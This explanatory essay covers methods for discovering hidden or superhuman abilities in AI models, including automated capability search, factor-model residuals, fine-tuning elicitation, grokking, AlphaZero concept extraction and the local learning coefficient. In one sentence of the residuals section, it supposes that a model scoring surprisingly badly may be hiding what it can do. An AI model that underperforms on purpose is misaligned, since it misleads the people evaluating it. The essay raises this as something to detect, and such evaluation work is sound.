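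People can think of only so many tests, and a model can invent them much faster. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune have one model act as a scientist and another as its subject. The scientist proposes a task, with instructions and a way to score the answer, and the subject attempts it several times. The scientist then records whether the results were surprising and uses the archive of past tasks to propose different ones. The program groups similar tasks so that a person can read about dozens of areas of ability instead of thousands of separate results.

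The researchers applied this to models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and found unexpected successes and unexpected failures. People who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Their agreement is encouraging for tasks that people can judge, but leaves open whether the scores would be right on tasks that people can't judge.

The scientist also learned from human writing, which limits the search however long it runs. It will tend to propose puzzles, essays and programs like the ones people have already written. It also decides which results are new and surprising, and it can overlook an ability it has no concept for. If the subject gave a correct answer that the scientist couldn't follow, the scientist might record a failure.

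But a familiar task can reveal an unfamiliar ability. Anyone can understand the instruction to win at chess, and following it led AlphaZero to concepts that were new to grandmasters. The search most needs a source of right answers outside the scientist. It could take a large scientific database, hide one measurement at a time, and ask the subject to predict it from the others. It would generate these tasks mechanically and grade each prediction against the hidden measurement, so nobody would need a theory of why the prediction was possible.

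A search that large would produce many false alarms. If it tried a million tasks and flagged results that would occur by chance once in a thousand, it would flag about 1,000 tasks even if the subject had no unusual ability. Repeating the flagged tasks on fresh data would cut the false alarms to about one. The larger problem is that almost all mechanically generated tasks are worthless. The search would find that some quantities predict others, but people would still have to work out which of the surprising results mattered.

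### Looking for results that general ability does not explain

Researchers can also search existing scores for a model that does much better on one task than its other results would lead them to expect. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most others, so a few underlying numbers, called factors, can reproduce most of a large table of results. With one factor, the score of model i on task j is

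score = mⱼ + λⱼ · fᵢ + residual

Here fᵢ is the model's general level, mⱼ is the score expected at level zero, and λⱼ is how strongly the task depends on the general level. The residual is the part of the score these terms don't explain. In this invented table, models A, B and C are older and D is new.

| Model | General level f | Coding | Law | Physics | Predicting molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
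| A | −20 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 25 |
| D | 30 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 65 |

One factor fits the older models' scores exactly. For each 20-point rise in the general level, their scores rise by 20 on the first three tasks and by 10 on molecules. Model D's scores on the first three tasks all imply a general level of 30, so its expected score on molecules is 15 + 0.5 × 30 = 30. It scored 65, a residual of 35.

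No table of real data fits perfectly, so the researchers would compare model D's 35-point residual with the typical size of a residual. If the typical size were about 4 points, model D's result would be worth investigating. The researchers would first check whether the answers had leaked into its training data. They could then give it new molecules and vary them to find out what its predictions depend on. A large negative residual can be just as useful, since a model that does surprisingly badly may be refusing to answer or hiding what it can do.

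In practice, residuals can be small even when the ability behind them is remarkable. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the general capabilities index, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software version. Astra's mathematics score is thus only 4 points above its general score, a gap similar to Claude Fable 5.1's 3-point lead in software (167, against 164 overall). Nobody could have inferred from Astra's 4 points that an earlier version of the model had solved ten open problems.

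Such an analysis can miss abilities in other ways. If a model becomes superhuman at everything at the same rate, all its results may fit the trend and leave no residual. If several new models share an unusual ability, the procedure may add a factor for it, and the residuals will disappear. Researchers should therefore examine new factors as well as residuals. The method also can't find an ability that affects none of the tasks in the table, so it works best with an automated search, which can add thousands of tasks that no one would have put in a benchmark.

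### Bringing out an ability by brief training

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few examples to forecast the abilities of larger models. Such fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model already had, provided that the training didn't teach them.

The simplest control is to give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability. Suppose 20 examples raise a new model's score from 5 to 70 percent but an older model's only from 5 to 8 percent, while 10,000 examples bring both to 75 percent. Since 10,000 examples evidently can teach the skill but 20 can't teach it to the older model, the new model probably had most of the skill before training. It may instead learn faster, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive.

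A second control is to train another copy on examples that have the right format but random answers. If its score rises almost as much, the original problem was probably the format. For example, the model may have been writing out its answer when the grader expected a letter.

Factual knowledge allows a more decisive test. Suppose the researchers train a model on 50 four-choice questions about melting points. Each answer supplies at most 2 bits of information, so all 50 supply at most 100 bits. If the model then gets 90 percent of 1,000 unrelated questions right, its answers contain about 1,370 bits of information about the answer key. It can't have learned all that from 50 answers, unless the questions themselves contained clues or some simple rule connects the facts.

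That exception matters for skills, because a short rule can produce any number of right answers. Five examples of a simple cipher may be enough to teach a model to decode whole books. Researchers can train on easy cases and test on ones that need steps the examples never used. They can also run the test on earlier saved copies of the same model. If the ability appears after ten examples in the final copy but not after a thousand in an earlier one, the pretraining between the two copies probably supplied most of it.

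Humans can't provide examples of a superhuman ability, but measurements can sometimes take their place, as in the melting-point experiment. Otherwise, researchers can use reinforcement learning with a verifier, though long training may create the ability they were trying to detect. That matters less if the goal is to find out whether a developer could soon have a dangerous model, because an ability that can be added with an afternoon's training is nearly as worrying as one the model already has.

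### A finite test of general ability

According to Genewein and colleagues, nobody knows how to build a finite test of general ability above human level. Testing an AI directly against their definition of superintelligence on 100 tasks, with 20,000 experts working for ten years on each, would take 20 million person-years, and the AI would be ten years old by the end.

Even if comparisons were cheaper, researchers would still have to choose the tasks, and nobody has a complete list of intellectual tasks to choose from. If such a list existed and an AI won on all 300 tasks drawn from it at random, researchers could be 95 percent confident that it would lose on no more than about 1 percent of the whole list. A test made from the tasks people happen to think of may leave out an entire area in which the AI is very bad, or one in which it is far better than anyone knows.

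The Legg–Hutter score does specify a complete list of tasks, but the list is infinite, and there is no general way to compute the program lengths that determine the tasks' weights. An agent's score would also depend almost entirely on very simple tasks, which makes it a poor guide to what people care about. A task that takes 1,000 bits to describe gets a weight of about 10^−301, and describing the task of running a hospital would take far more bits than that.

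Developers can extend a scale upward without a complete list of abilities. Benchmark stitching uses models that have taken several tests to put all the tests on one scale. When models saturate an old test, researchers can add a harder one. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound basis for extrapolating capabilities. The method can show that a new model is better than the last one at the kinds of tasks people already know how to set and grade. Someone would still have to invent the first test for an ability unlike those that such tasks measure.

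## Looking for abilities inside the model

Researchers would depend less on inventing the right test if they could see an ability forming inside a network. This is possible in principle because training changes the model's parameters at every step, while a test score depends only on the model's answers. A partly formed mechanism may not affect any answers yet, or another mechanism may suppress its effect. So far, researchers have observed abilities forming mostly in networks small enough to analyze in detail.

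### A network that learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest.

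The model soon got every practice question right but did badly on the test, because it had only memorized answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle, like a position on a clock with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by turning through both angles. It scores each possible answer c with terms of the form

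cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With k = 14, however, an answer that is off by 8 also gets 0.998. The network avoids this confusion by using five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores only 1.4. When the researchers removed these frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than before.

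Once they knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss on practice questions without the five frequencies (the "excluded loss") and the loss with only those frequencies (the "restricted loss"). The excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on memory, and the restricted loss falls as the clock method becomes good enough to work alone.

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Loss on test questions |
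|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the practice answers | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It builds the clock method; excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It discards the memorized answers | Drops suddenly |

The network thus developed an ability over 8,000 passes while its loss on both sets of questions stayed flat. The researchers had trained it with a penalty on large parameters, which was probably the cause. The clock method needs smaller parameters than memorizing does, so training gradually shifted the network from memorizing to the clock method. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never grokked.

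The researchers did all of this in hindsight, since they learned which five frequencies to track by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the usual procedure. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't predict when the accuracy would jump. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work showing that transformers learn modular addition by either of two algorithms, the one this network used and an unfamiliar one called "Pizza". A measure built for one could mislead researchers about a network that used the other.

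### Finding three bits out of fifty

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task that gives no partial credit. A network receives a string of random bits, for example 50, and must determine whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1, without being told which three. With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a network that has found two of the right bits still does no better than guessing. During training, the network's error typically stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly.

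Training does not seem to find the right set by luck, though it can look that way. A lucky search would sometimes finish early, and none did in a million runs on a small version of the task. The time a run took also depended mainly on the network's random starting values, and much less on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues show mathematically that, for some simple networks, the training updates carry a slightly different signal for the bits that matter than for the rest. The difference is too small to change any answer at first, but it accumulates. They detected this by tracking the largest change in any parameter since the start of training, which grew during the flat period. This measure can be computed without knowing which bits matter, but it doesn't reveal what the network is learning, and the researchers chose it because of their analysis of this task.

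In this kind of learning, progress builds up within a run, so training a thousand separate copies is a poor substitute for a longer run and would not find the answer a thousand times sooner.

### An ability that prompts could not reach

A model can also have a usable ability before ordinary prompts bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen, and used another program to judge the results.

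With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100 percent accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. The researchers then tested copies saved during training, adjusting the model's internal activations as it drew, along the direction that corresponded to a concept such as "blue". This way, all five runs could produce small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the color in the prompt worked from about the same point. So even in the successful runs, the ability had existed for about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts revealed it.

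Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, and then both began to work at the same time. This suggests the intervention wasn't simply making pictures bluer, since pushing the model toward blue could have done that earlier too. The researchers also put the part of a finished model that processes prompts into earlier copies of the same model, and those copies began to succeed at around the same point. The later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to something the model could already draw.

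The gap can be much longer. In a test with photographs of celebrities, the model still could not draw women with hats on request after 2 million training steps, although it could do so with internal intervention from about 500,000 steps.

Park and colleagues found that this ability appeared abruptly even inside the model, whereas the clock method had formed gradually. So looking inside a model can reveal an ability earlier than prompting does, but may give no warning before the ability arises. The experiment also involved simple combinations of things the models had seen, and the researchers knew which combination to look for.

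### Extracting new chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a better place to look for something people lack, because it plays chess far better than anyone and learned only from its own games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network still contains many human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts unfamiliar to people.

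They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since these probably involve something the program learned late. In each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. At each step of a line, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, with 16,384 in one of the layers they used. They looked for a direction v, meaning a set of weights for those numbers, that satisfied

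v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the state in the chosen line and z⁻ the state in a rejected one. Suppose the state had only three numbers and was (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) would qualify, because it gives 5 for the chosen line and 3 for the rejected one. Since many directions can satisfy such conditions, the method favors those that use few of the numbers.

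To find the useful directions, the researchers collected positions in which a given direction fitted AlphaZero's choice of plan. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This teachability stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions.

The researchers then filtered for novelty. They recorded the network's internal states on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a candidate direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

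Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
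| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

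All four players improved, but the study is very small. Scores went up on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and went down on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With gains and losses spread like that, the standard error can't be below about 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported. No grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so the players may just have learned to look for odd-looking moves, though Schut and colleagues point out that players this strong do so anyway. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned considerably less from random positions than from the selected ones, which makes it more likely that the selected positions taught something specific.

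This is fairly good evidence that a network can hold useful ideas that the best human players don't use. It is weaker evidence of ideas beyond human reach, because the players seem to have learned some of them from a handful of examples. Much of the novelty also came from how AlphaZero combined known ideas, such as provoking a weakness. The teachability filter may have made these results more likely by discarding anything a weaker program couldn't learn quickly. If AlphaZero has a concept that no person could learn, it may have been among the 97.6 percent that the filter discarded. The study doesn't test the abstraction barrier, since that hypothesis is about systems trained on human concepts.

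In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones. They call the deeper representations alien, but this result doesn't show that the deeper layers contain nonhuman concepts. Those layers may just have dropped information that the network no longer needed to choose a move.

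### How tightly the data pin a network down

Researchers can use the local learning coefficient to look for changes in a network without knowing what it is learning. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. If it is low, many small changes to the parameters don't make the predictions worse.

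Suppose a network has just two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss below some small number ε fill a circle of area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller also makes the area 100 times smaller. If the loss is only x², then y doesn't matter, and the good settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller then shrinks the strip only tenfold. In general, the volume V of good settings shrinks roughly as

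V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. It is 1 for the circle and ½ for the strip.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers estimate λ by nudging the parameters at random many times, with one pull toward low loss and another toward the original values, and seeing how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the original parameters)

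Here n is the number of examples and β sets the strength of the pull toward low loss.

The theory also offers an explanation of sudden changes. An idealized learner, which weighs every possible parameter setting by how well it fits n examples, approximately prefers the region with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · log n

where L is the loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives figures for a tiny network that has to fit six features into two dimensions. One solution represents five of them, with a loss of 0.0687 and a coefficient of 7. Another represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5. With 100 examples, the totals are about 39 and 44, so the simpler solution wins. With 1,000 examples they are about 117 and 107, and the more accurate one wins. The data grew smoothly, but at some point in between, the preferred solution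 switched.

*Patterning* (2026) explains that if two solutions have the same loss, the learner favors the one with the lower coefficient. The coefficient can therefore distinguish networks that would get identical scores. However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for the idealized learner and doesn't apply directly to gradient descent.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the run into stages at the points where the coefficient leveled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

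| Training steps | Main change they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicting which token usually follows another |
| 900 to 6,500 | Predicting common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Parts that continue a pattern from earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | None |

The parts of a model that continue a pattern are called induction heads. Once "Tycho Brahe" has appeared in a text, a model with induction heads can predict "Brahe" after the next "Tycho", even if the name was never in its training data. The components that later formed the induction heads began working together in the stage from 900 to 6,500 training steps, before the researchers could measure any effect on the model's output. They could detect this only because they already knew how induction heads work.

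Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up as separate stages, and they haven't established that changes in the coefficient cause changes in ability. The coefficient also fell between 6,500 and 8,500 steps, which suggests that the model became simpler, and they can't fully explain why.

### Larger models and unexplained structure

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to larger language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites earlier work on open research models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model. But those researchers had no independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against, and they hadn't separated the coefficient from Fisher information, an older measure of how much each parameter matters.

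Interpreting the results may be harder than computing them. *Math for AI safety* mentions that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. At ten minutes each, 30,000 structures would take one person two and a half working years to review. Ten minutes might be enough to recognize a structure that responds to French verbs, but probably not one that responds to something nobody has a word for.

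Even in the 3-million-parameter model, no one has identified the main change after step 17,000. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which studies the model with a newer technique, still lists it as undetermined. Nobody would suspect such a small model of superhuman abilities, so an unexplained change is not in itself a sign of a superhuman ability. But if a much larger model developed an ability wholly unlike ours, the first sign might also be a bend in a curve or a direction that no one can explain.

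Researchers could still use such a sign to choose which saved copies of the model to compare. They could run an automated search for abilities on a copy from before the change and one from after it, and look for tasks that only the later copy can do. They could also use the teachability test from the AlphaZero study, which shows whether a direction is useful without anyone having to understand it. They would train a weaker model on examples selected using the direction and see whether it improved on new ones. This test requires a reliable source of right answers, which AlphaZero's own search provided in chess but most subjects lack.
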